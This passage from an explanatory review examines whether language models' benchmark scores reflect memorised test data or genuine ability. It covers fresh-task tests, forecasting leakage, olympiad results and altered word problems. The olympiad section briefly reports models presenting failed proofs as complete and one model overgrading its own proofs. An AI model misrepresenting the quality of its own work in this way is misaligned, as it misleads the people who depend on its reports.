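Newer models do much better on fresh tasks. On the 57 tasks from February 2026, SWE-rebench (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 first with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4%. GPT-5.2 is the better test because OpenAI released it in December 2025, before any of those tasks existed, and its reported training cutoff was in August. With so few tasks, the margin of error on its score is about 12 points either way, but recall of exact copies can't explain a score anywhere near that high. The benchmark had grown to 860 tasks by June (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*).

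### Other reasons for a drop, or for none

Old and new problems can differ greatly. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions based on sources from after their training cutoffs as on older ones. GPT-5.2 scored 51.0% on the older questions and 72.6% on the newer ones. Not having seen a question is no advantage, so the newer ones were probably easier, or the samples were too small to trust. GPT-5.4's newer sample had only three questions. If the mix of questions caused GPT-5.2's 20-point rise, it could also cause a similar drop in another test.

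The testing procedure can change too. Kimi K2.5 solved 37.9% of January's SWE-rebench tasks and 58.5% of February's. In between, the organizers removed an 80-step limit and started giving models the names of some functions that the tests call. The model was the same, so the rise must have come from the tasks, the procedure or chance.

A model's knowledge also goes out of date. *Mind the Gap* (2021) reports that language models predict text less accurately the further it is from their training period. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical cases, 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases from after their cutoffs than on the full set, by at most 3.99%. Contamination could explain this, but so could new treatments that the models had never read about. This doubt applies less to mathematics and programming contests, because the methods they require, such as finding the shortest path through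 a network, remain valid.

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed that the plain comparison can mislead. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, a pattern that testers usually take for contamination. Models know more about the months just before their cutoff, and this knowledge helps most with events soon afterward.

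#### When the cutoff is wrong

Stated cutoffs are often imprecise, and some developers don't disclose one. *ExeCRE* (2026) notes that DeepSeek gave none for V3.2. Other developers may give a date only for pretraining, although later training stages use newer text. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had trained on a small amount of data from after its cutoff.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023. Asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping that year, the model answered that it knew of no meeting. When its instructions listed its cutoff as November, it gave the correct date and city. Paleka and colleagues caution that it could have guessed, because newspapers in October were already discussing a November meeting.

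If a model's training cutoff is later than stated, some of the "new" problems predate it, which shrinks or hides the drop in scores. Testers can avoid this by using only problems published after the model's release, as long as its parameters stay fixed and it has no web access during the test. SWE-rebench turns off web search for some of the coding programs it tests, since a program that can search may find the real fix.

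### Separating difficulty from exposure

Comparing two models can show how much of a drop is due to harder problems. The standard method is *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts one model's change from the other's. In this invented example, Model A was trained before the new problems appeared, and Model B was trained later on text that contained both the old and new problems.

| | Old problems | New problems | Change |
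|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, exposed to the old set only | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| Model B, exposed to both sets | 72% | 68% | −4 points |

Both sets were in Model B's training data, so its 4-point drop reflects difficulty. The same rise in difficulty accounts for 4 points of Model A's 20-point drop, and exposure accounts for the other 16. Without exposure, Model A would have scored about 54% on the old problems instead of 70%.

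This works only if greater difficulty would lower both models' scores equally. If Model B has memorized nearly all the problems, the added difficulty of the new ones will barely lower its score, and the 16-point estimate will be too high. If the new problems had less time to spread across the web before Model B was trained, part of its drop reflects less exposure to them, and the estimate will be too low.

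Zhang and Stadie applied the method to 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, using models from 2025 as Model B. They looked only at problems from within 160 days of a given date, so that difficulty had less time to change. GPT-4o lost 9.0 points relative to the newer models at its own cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 9.5 at its own. Neither showed a significant loss at the other dates they tried. A general rise in difficulty would not produce drops at a different date for each model, so this is strong evidence that exposure had raised both scores.

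*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) compares GPT-4o's scores across programming languages. The model solved 52.0% of the Java tasks from before its cutoff and 32.8% of the later ones. Its Scala score dropped by 14.2 points, to 21.6%, while its scores stayed level in OCaml and Haskell, for which there is much less training text. This pattern is consistent with contamination, but GPT-4o already scored poorly in OCaml and Haskell, so those scores had less room to fall.

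The choice of the second model affects the estimate of contamination. Zhang and Stadie found no significant sign of contamination when they compared several current models with a well-matched one on forecasting questions. The estimate for their main model rose when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead. A weak model gains little from knowing about recent events, so it can't show how much a strong model legitimately gains.

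A series of versions of one model, each with a different training cutoff, avoids some of these problems. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes such a series for models that read old central-bank statements and may remember what inflation did next. But a single year contains too few varied outcomes to tell whether a model remembers a particular quarter.

#### Why a level score doesn't prove a clean test

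A model can score equally well on old and new problems even if it memorized some of the old ones, because the old ones may have been harder. Zhang and Stadie prove that adding questions doesn't resolve this if the tester has only the model's own scores. Suppose the model's average error on old questions is 0.10, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. Without memorization, the error could have been anything from 0.10 to 1, so contamination may have improved the score by any amount from 0 to 0.90. To narrow that range, the tester needs a second model or an assumption, for example that ability doesn't jump suddenly at the cutoff.

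Several recent tests that show no clear drop are therefore less reassuring than they look. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports no consistent decline on newer exams. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which programs try to rediscover published findings, also finds no consistent advantage for older tasks, and it at least groups its tasks by difficulty. But it has only 40 tasks, and some of its margins of error exceed 20 points, so it could easily miss a real drop.

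### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Forecasting questions are a stricter test than new contest problems, because their answers don't exist yet when a model responds. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only such questions. Some come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A program generates the others from databases of, for example, share prices or armed conflicts. The main measure is the *Brier score*, (*p* − *y*)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

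*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a forecasting benchmark and found that models did worse on it than superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model, and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

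AI systems seem to have reached parity with superforecasters a little early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed a system from Cassi AI first among the AI entries. Neither that system nor the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind differed from the superforecasters by a statistically significant amount. These entries may search for news and combine several models, so the results don't measure what one language model can do from memory.

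The human scores date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with today's systems. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this pits current systems against human forecasts from two years ago. The company has a commercial interest, but the institute concedes the point and planned a new human round for fall 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots on FutureEval, another forecasting test.

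Forecasters can also do well on market questions without much skill, because they are given the current market price, which is itself a good forecast, and can copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, and found none that beat the price by more than chance would explain. Beating the price is therefore a hard test, but the result also makes market scores poor evidence of independent judgment in people or models. The database questions are better in this respect because no betting market supplies an answer, but they follow a few fixed templates, so practice on past data can help a lot.

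#### Pretending not to know

Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often ask a model about past events as if they had not yet happened. In these retrospective tests, unlike in live forecasting, the answers can leak to the model, and Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this happens.

The model may deduce an answer from the fact that someone is asking. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses only questions with known answers, and one of them, from 2021, is whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a "yes" could not be known yet and the answer must be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason.

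Date-limited web searches also leak later information, because publishers update pages without changing the date and search engines rank old pages using newer data. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a forecast. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happened. Its Brier score would be (0.4 − 1)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie show that, in general, moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of the error.

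They also tested this by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-like documents, but with the outcomes removed for one copy. The Brier score on a question improved by about 0.01 on average when one document stated the outcome, and by 0.063 when 64 documents did. The formula predicted most of the gains well but overstated them on the hardest questions.

Zhang and Stadie found one likely case of leakage among current models, GPT-5.5. They compared its retrospective forecasts with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made in real time. Relative to those forecasts, GPT-5.5 did better by 0.078 on events just before its December 2025 cutoff than on events just after. When they compared GPT-5.5 with models from other companies, the difference was 0.034 and not significant, so the finding is only suggestive.

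### What new problems can exclude

A model may be able to solve unseen problems even if contamination raised its old score. In the invented example, exposure accounts for 16 points of Model A's old score of 70%, yet the model still solves half of the new problems. A critic would be right that exposure inflated the old score, but the new results show that the model doesn't only recite.

If a model does as well on new problems as on older ones of equal difficulty, and the cutoff is right, the exact-copy version of the objection is false for that test. The near-duplicate version may still be true, because a new problem can be a reworded old one. A contest in 2026 might ask about two pumps that fill a pool, and a model that had stored many copies of the bath problem with different times could solve it. Ruling out this version requires searching older material for reworded copies of the new problems,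 and contests do sometimes reuse old problems.

Even a careful search for reworded copies doesn't rule out the same-method version of the objection, because a new problem can be solved by a method that was already in the training data. Most of the duplicates of CodeForces problems in Olmo 3's training data used the same algorithm with a different story, and a contest held after training could use those algorithms again.

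Testing on new problems also doesn't rule out the same-task version of the objection. Badertdinov and colleagues published more than 21,000 software repair tasks for developers to train models on, collected in the same way as the tasks in their benchmark. Heavy training on bugs of the same kind could therefore explain GPT-5.2's 64.4% on new bugs. But a critic who gives this explanation accepts that the model can repair bugs it has never seen.

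## Olympiads and programming contests sat as they happened

A problem written after training is a good test only if it isn't an old problem in new words, and mathematical olympiads check for this more carefully than most contests. For the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the most prestigious contest for school students, participating countries propose problems in secret, a committee draws up a shortlist, and the team leaders choose six. The committee and leaders reject problems they recognize, but an old problem that none of them has seen can get through. Contestants first see the problems when the exam starts. If a model has already finished training and is given the same problems within hours, it can't have trained on the published solutions.

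IMO contestants have to write full proofs. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42, and graders follow a scheme that sets how many points each step earns. A correct guess at the final answer gets little or nothing.

Contests also come with human scores, which help when new questions may be harder than old ones. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place. The project compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, which has 30 questions with numerical answers. After adjusting for difficulty using the human scores, it found that many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected on the 2024 questions, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less famous contest run by students at Harvard and MIT. Exposure to the old questions had probably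 inflated many AIME 2024 scores.

### From 5% to full marks in sixteen months

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested language models on the six problems of the March 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of their release. The four graders had all been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them independently graded each solution out of 7 points, using a scheme the researchers had built from solutions on a forum for contest mathematics. None of the first six models tested scored above 5%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which got 86.7% on that year's AIME, averaged 0.9 points out of 42.

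Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of language models, called the results dismal and stressed that the timing left "virtually no chance of data leakage". He was right about the timing, and the same reasoning applies when a model passes.

The errors fit the same-task version of the objection, since the models had practiced getting answers and proof was a different task. Reinforcement learning had rewarded them for final answers that a program could find inside a box, and many of them boxed an answer even when the problem asked for a proof. In one problem, Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the condition, then boxed only the number 2. The models also presented nearly all of their failed proofs as complete.

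That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the IMO, for 35 points and a gold medal. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's description of the conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in ordinary language. IMO graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI hired former IMO medalists to mark its own.

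Publicly available models did much worse. In MathArena's test, GPT-5 came first with 16 points, 3 short of a bronze medal. For each problem, the model wrote 32 proofs and picked one by judging them against each other in a knockout tournament. One grader, after looking at some of the raw proofs, estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this step. The procedure gives the model no information about the right answer, so it doesn't weaken the result as evidence against recall. However, contest scores do depend heavily on how much computation the entrant uses.

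Software grades programming contests by running each program on hidden test cases, so they need no human graders. The Decoder reported that at the 2025 final of the ICPC, the main contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11.

The first perfect scores by AI systems at the IMO came in July 2026. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), scored 42 out of 42. Huawei announced the same score for its system. Seven of the 666 human contestants had full marks.

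Companies got the problems only after the human contestants had finished and had to submit their solutions by a deadline, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Xiaohongshu says the rules banned human help and the IMO's organizers graded the proofs. No company could have retrained a large model on leaked solutions in the time available. A system with web access might have looked up the solutions, so the result is evidence of ability only if the systems were also offline.

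Huawei's entry is weaker evidence about language models in general, because it was an agent built for contests and could use outside tools for algebra and for drawing geometric figures (钟, 2026, *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*). But InternetUA also reports that Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four other leading models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all four scored a perfect 42. Das announced these scores on LinkedIn, so they carry less weight than official grades. If they are right, a system didn't have to be built for contests to get a perfect score.

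#### Other contests in 2026

MathArena's newer results support the same conclusion. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and the February 2026 HMMT, and 98% on the 2026 USAMO. OpenAI published its report on GPT-5.5 in April, a month after the USAMO, so this test is weaker at ruling out leaked solutions than one run within hours of the contest. But the older GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the USAMO, so leaked solutions could explain only a few points of GPT-5.5's score, unless GPT-5.4 was trained on them too.

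The grading had also changed by the 2026 USAMO, when three language models marked the proofs and people then reviewed every solution. The review was necessary because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own proofs 85.7% when they deserved 74.4%. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate grader, and its marks differed from the final ones by less than a point for each of the three models compared.

The official jury of the December 2025 Putnam, a contest for American undergraduates, graded entries from language models, knowing that they came from models. The best was a DeepSeek model that ran inside a separate proof-writing program. It scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human contestants.

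### Forum questions that matched the AIME

Some problems on a new exam may still closely resemble problems already online. When the first half of the 2025 AIME took place in February, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos was surprised that even very small models got a fair number of questions right. He searched the web for similar questions with OpenAI's Deep Research and soon found the first problem on the question-and-answer site Quora.

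Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1* reproduces the AIME problem, which is to find the sum of all bases *b* larger than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b*, "17" means *b* + 7 and "97" means 9*b* + 7. The Quora question is directly to find the bases in which *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. From there both problems have the same solution. Since 9*b* + 7 equals 9(*b* + 7) − 56, *b* + 7 has to divide 56. With *b* above 9, *b* + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so *b* is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70.

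The Quora page contains a near-duplicate of the problem, which the committee evidently missed. A model that had memorized the page would only need to translate the notation and add two numbers.

Balunovic and colleagues then searched for all 30 AIME problems and all 30 from the February 2025 HMMT, again with Deep Research. They list similar questions for eight of the AIME problems, including two that Papailiopoulos had reported, and for one from HMMT. Some matches are less close than the first. One is a forum thread about finding the positive integers *n* for which *n* + 3 divides *n*<sup>2</sup> + 27. The AIME problem paired with it has a different expression but can be solved with the same trick of looking at the remainder, so this match fits the same-method version better.

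A comparison of models' scores on the eight matched problems and the other 22 would be useful, but nobody seems to have published one. Balunovic and colleagues say only that the matched problems are mostly easy and don't affect the overall results. Even if models scored higher on the matched problems, that might only be because those problems are easier.

The total scores limit how much the matched problems could explain. At its highest setting, o3-mini, which OpenAI had released before the exam, averaged 26 right answers out of 30. Even if it solved all eight matched problems purely from memory and would otherwise have failed them all, it still solved 18 of the other 22, or 82%. DeepSeek's smallest reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 6 out of 30, and all 6 could have been matched problems. Near-duplicates could therefore explain everything that surprised Papailiopoulos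 about the small models, but little of the strong models' scores. This assumes there were only eight matches, and a more thorough search might find others.

Only one HMMT problem had a match, so the contest offers a rough check. If near-duplicates had inflated the AIME scores, models should have done worse relative to people on HMMT than on AIME.

| | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
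| Top 1% of human contestants | 84.4% | 66.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| o1 (medium) | 81.7% | 48.3% |

OpenAI's o3-mini did about as well as the top 1% on both the AIME and HMMT. Its o1 roughly matched that on the AIME but did much worse on HMMT. o1 may have been helped on the AIME by near-duplicates in its training data, or it may have coped less well with harder problems. Near-duplicates aren't needed to explain o3-mini's scores.

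### Marks on the least standard problems

Olympiad problems draw on a known stock of techniques, which students learn by working through past exams. Models get the same practice on a far larger scale. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (Mahdavi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated way to turn olympiad problems from the web into training data. A model could therefore score well on a new exam because it has practiced every technique the exam requires, which is the same-task version of the objection.

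Balunovic and colleagues overstate how well new contests avoid this problem when they argue that the contests require "new high-level reasoning strategies." Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) goes through the 2025 problems one by one and finds that several can be solved with the obvious approach.

If the same-task version is true, a model should do best on problems with a standard approach, whether or not people find them hard, and fail on those that need a new idea. The next table shows the 2025 marks alongside difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. His ratings run from 5 for the easiest of these problems to 50 for the hardest. The marks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are averages from MathArena's graders. The last column applies to both OpenAI's and Google's experimental models.

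| Problem | Rating | What it takes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Experimental models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | One geometric insight | 1.0 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 20 | Long geometric grind | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 3 | 25 | The obvious substitutions | 5.0 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | Working through cases | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | The obvious approach | 4.0 | 6.8 | 7 |
| 6 | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

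Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fit the prediction well. It got its best mark on problem 3, which people found the hardest of the first five, and almost no marks on problem 1, which they found the easiest. Problem 3 asks about functions that satisfy a divisibility condition, and trying prime numbers in that condition soon leads to a solution. GPT-5's results fit less well, because it did best on two standard problems but poorly on problem 3.

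Problem 1 is to find how many of the lines covering a triangular grid of points can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. A person notices that, with four or more lines, one of them has to run along a side. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so the argument takes a sentence. Both experimental models proved this step with paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI thinks they lack the spatial intuition that makes the step easy for people. The length of their proofs also makes it unlikely that they had memorized a human solution to this problem or a closely related one.

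The zero on problem 6 isn't strong support for the same-task version. Problem 6 is one of only three IMO problems since 2000 that Chen rated 50. A model that knew only standard techniques would have solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, but so would a model that could invent new ideas, though not as well as the five contestants who got full marks. The exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50, where the two models' results would have differed. A year earlier, Google's AlphaProof, a specialized system that writes proofs in a formal language, had solved an IMO problem rated 40, though Epoch AI didn't find its solution very insightful. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that the publicly available version of Google's Deep Think reached bronze level on the 2025 exam, and that the testers didn't see it solve IMO problems that needed more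 creativity.

#### What a perfect paper adds

A score of 42 requires a full solution to every problem, including the least standard one. The 2026 paper was not easy to finish. The IMO's official *Team Score Distribution* shows that the six members of the second-placed US team together lost no points on problems 1 and 4 and only four on problem 5. They got 28 of a possible 42 points on problem 2, 27 on problem 3 and 30 on problem 6. Only two of them fully solved problem 3.

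These perfect scores are the best contest evidence against the same-task version, which predicted that models would lose points on at least some of the problems that separated the strongest students. But the scores don't refute it, because students lose points on problems that are long or use a technique they haven't practiced, as well as on problems that need a new idea. A model that has practiced every technique and doesn't tire would lose points only where a new idea is needed. To find out whether the 2026 problems needed new ideas, someone would have to judge how standard each one was, ideally without knowing which were hard for the models.

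The problems most likely to need a new idea are in Apex, a set of 12 that the MathArena team collected in August 2025 from that year's contests. Every model they tried had failed all 12. By May 2026 the best score on the set was 80%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. The newer models must have gained something, since the 2025 models' techniques weren't enough for these problems. But the problems had been public since 2025, so their solutions could have entered the newer models' training data, and the exact-copy version of the objection could be true again.

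The rise in USAMO scores from under 5% to 98% in a year also has two possible explanations. Developers may have begun training their models on proofs, after training them mostly on final answers. Epoch AI suggests instead that in March 2025 models such as o3-mini already had much of what they needed to write good proofs and were only a small improvement away. Both may be true. Practice with final answers still didn't guarantee good proofs in 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 78% on MathArena's final-answer contests and 47% on the USAMO.

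How strongly olympiad results count against the same-task version depends on what counts as a type of problem. If a type is narrow, for example "divisibility conditions that you can simplify by trying prime numbers", the version makes predictions that could fail, and the 2026 results count against it. If the type is "olympiad problems", it includes every IMO problem, even those that only a handful of contestants can solve. They all have short statements, need only school mathematics and have a solution that a very good student can find in an afternoon. No olympiad score could count against this broader reading, because committees set only problems of that type.

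## Generated and altered problems

A program can write thousands of new problems in a second, while an olympiad sets six a year. For some tasks there are more possible problems than any training data could hold. A model could in principle memorize the sums of all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, but there are about 10<sup>40</sup> ordered pairs of twenty-digit numbers. Even if each of the 30 trillion tokens in some of Llama 4's training runs had been a different worked sum, they would have covered less than one pair in 10<sup>26</sup>. Like Block's table of conversations, a table of these sums would be impossible to build, so a model that reliably adds random twenty-digit numbers must be calculating.

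### What counting can and can't show

OpenAI made an early version of this argument in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random additions and 2,000 random subtractions of numbers below 1,000, and GPT-3 got 80.2% of the additions and 94.2% of the subtractions right. OpenAI then searched the training data for the same problems, written with symbols or with words such as "plus", and found 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a 1, a mistake people make when they calculate, not when they look up an answer.

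There are only a million pairs of numbers below 1,000, and a model with 175 billion parameters probably has room to store the sums of them all. So for numbers of this size, the evidence against memorization depends on the search for copies in the training text, which would have missed sums set out in columns or tables. Still, even if the search found only a tenth of the copies, all the copies together would cover less than 9% of the additions tested. The evidence from five-digit numbers doesn't depend on the search. GPT-3 got only 9% to 10% of those sums right, but there are ten billion such pairs, so its score corresponds to about a billion correct sums. It is hard to believe that its training text contained that many.

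GPT-3 did recite some sums. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that it correctly answered 99999999 when asked to add 12345678 and 87654321. When the researchers dropped the last digit of the second number, GPT-3 still answered 99999999 instead of 21111110. A survey, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), adds that models are more accurate at arithmetic with numbers that appear more often in ordinary text. The same model can evidently calculate some sums and remember others.

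The counting argument doesn't rule out that a model learned a method from examples, even if it can't store the cases. A child learns to add from an explanation and some practice, and the web has plenty of both. Success on random sums therefore refutes the exact-copy version of the objection but not the same-method or same-task versions. The method a model learned may also differ from the one taught in school. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has no single general procedure for adding numbers of different lengths. Testing only one length wouldn't reveal this.

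### Four ways to change a known problem

Most tasks are harder to generate than sums. For word problems, testers usually change a public question and compare the model's scores on the two versions. For example, the bath problem becomes a template when *a* and *b* replace the two times: "One tap fills a bath in *a* minutes and another fills it in *b* minutes. How long do they take together?" The answer is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). A program can pick values, keep the pairs that give a whole number of minutes, and print as many questions as the tester wants.

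Changing the numbers in a problem is the mildest alteration. The table shows this change and three others, each with the answer a model would give if it recited the original answer or repeated the original method without noticing the change.

| Change | The new problem | Right answer | Answer from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | The taps take 24 and 40 minutes | 15 | 12 |
| Irrelevant clause | The first tap is 5 years older than the second | 12 | Something with a 5 in it |
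| Old method fails | The second tap is a drain that empties the bath in 30 minutes | 60 | 12 |
| Altered rules | The same words, but with all numbers in base 5 | 11 (six minutes) | 12 |

### New numbers

In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues created Functional MATH by turning problems from the MATH benchmark into templates for generating new versions. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' accuracy was 58% to 80% lower on the new versions, so a model that solved half of the originals would have solved 10% to 21% of the new ones. The best model in that test was GPT-4.

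On newer models, this drop is much smaller or absent. Huang and colleagues made small changes, mostly to the numbers, in 279 of the hardest MATH problems. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the originals and 95.0% of the changed problems. GPT-4o's score fell from 67.0% to 62.0%.

The scores of MetaMath-13B, one of the 18 models tested, show what recitation looks like. On problems from MATH's practice set, which developers are free to train on, it fell from 32.3% to 7.3% when the problems were changed. On problems from the test set, it scored 5.2% before the change and 7.8% after. The model did better on the practice problems than on the test problems only when they had their original wording.

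The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic*. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 GSM8K questions and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and a set of questions with an irrelevant clause added. These are the scores of some of the 25 models they tested.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
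|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues saw the drops from the first column to the second as a sign of contamination, and suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data. But most of these drops are small, and the original set has only 100 questions.

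#### How much a score on 100 questions can wobble

If a model has probability *p* of getting each of *n* questions right, its score has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of the 100 originals right, so its standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12/100), or about 0.032. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, 6.4 points either way. Its drop of 5.9 points is inside the margin. (For tests this short the formula gives margins that are a little too narrow, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Position*.)

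*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, applies a similar test to all 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new versions of the problems and one did significantly better. Two of these four results look doubtful. In the Apple table, the base and chat models of Gemma 7B have identical scores on the new problems, as do those of Llama 3 8B, probably because someone copied a number into the wrong row. On the original problems, the two Gemma scores are 17 points apart and the two Llama scores are 13 points apart.

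Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the critics are using the wrong model of reasoning. They argue that a student who understands a question should get every version of it right, so chance variation between versions is a sign that something is missing. They concede that the drops they report are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. Their reply is partly convincing for sums as easy as these, but it counts every slip as evidence against reasoning, and making an arithmetic error is a different failure from choosing the wrong numbers to add.

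The better evidence for a real drop is that 22 of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions. But these results aren't independent, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. Anything that made the new versions harder, such as larger numbers, would lower all the scores together. In one original question, a child has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can't reproduce the original. An article in ICLR Blogposts estimates that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points through addition mistakes alone, even if it always chose the right operations.

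The bath problem shows why templates tend to end up with larger numbers. Only 22 pairs of different times between 10 and 60 minutes give a whole-number answer, so a tester who wants 50 versions has to allow longer times. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they widened their ranges for this reason. They checked that models rarely make mistakes with numbers of that size, but a small loss of accuracy at each step could still account for much of a small drop in score. A template can also produce far fewer problems than it seems to, and a model could easily memorize all 22 of these.

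*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that treats the versions of a question as related. Scores changed significantly for eight models. The effect disappeared in four of the eight after allowing for larger numbers, and in five of the eight under all four of the other prompt formats tested, some of which asked for the answer as a short program. These are all small models from 2024 or earlier, and a non-significant drop may still be real. But very little support remains for the claim that models in general do much worse when the numbers change.

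GPT-4o's scores of 95.0% and 94.9% are more informative than the drops, because a model that relied on exact copies of the questions should show a large drop. The scores don't rule out reliance on near-duplicates, since GSM8K has been public for years, and its training set and many imitations contain similar questions with different numbers.

### A clause that changes nothing

Adding irrelevant clauses lowered scores much more. All 25 models did significantly worse, so the drop can't be noise. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

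Mirzadeh and colleagues think the models turn each phrase into an operation because such phrases worked that way in training. They put eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra clause, in the prompt. This should have made it obvious which numbers mattered, but it hardly helped most of the models they discuss. The result fits the same-task version of the objection, because school word problems seldom contain a number the solver doesn't need.

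Another explanation is that the models took the clause as a hint. People usually have a reason for mentioning that some kiwis are small, so a reader could suppose that the small ones don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a 2026 attempt to test this with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. On the full set, the drop was close to the one Apple had found. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 questions whose clauses it judged truly irrelevant. On those, the models scored 0 to 2 points lower than they did without the clauses, and no drop was statistically significant.

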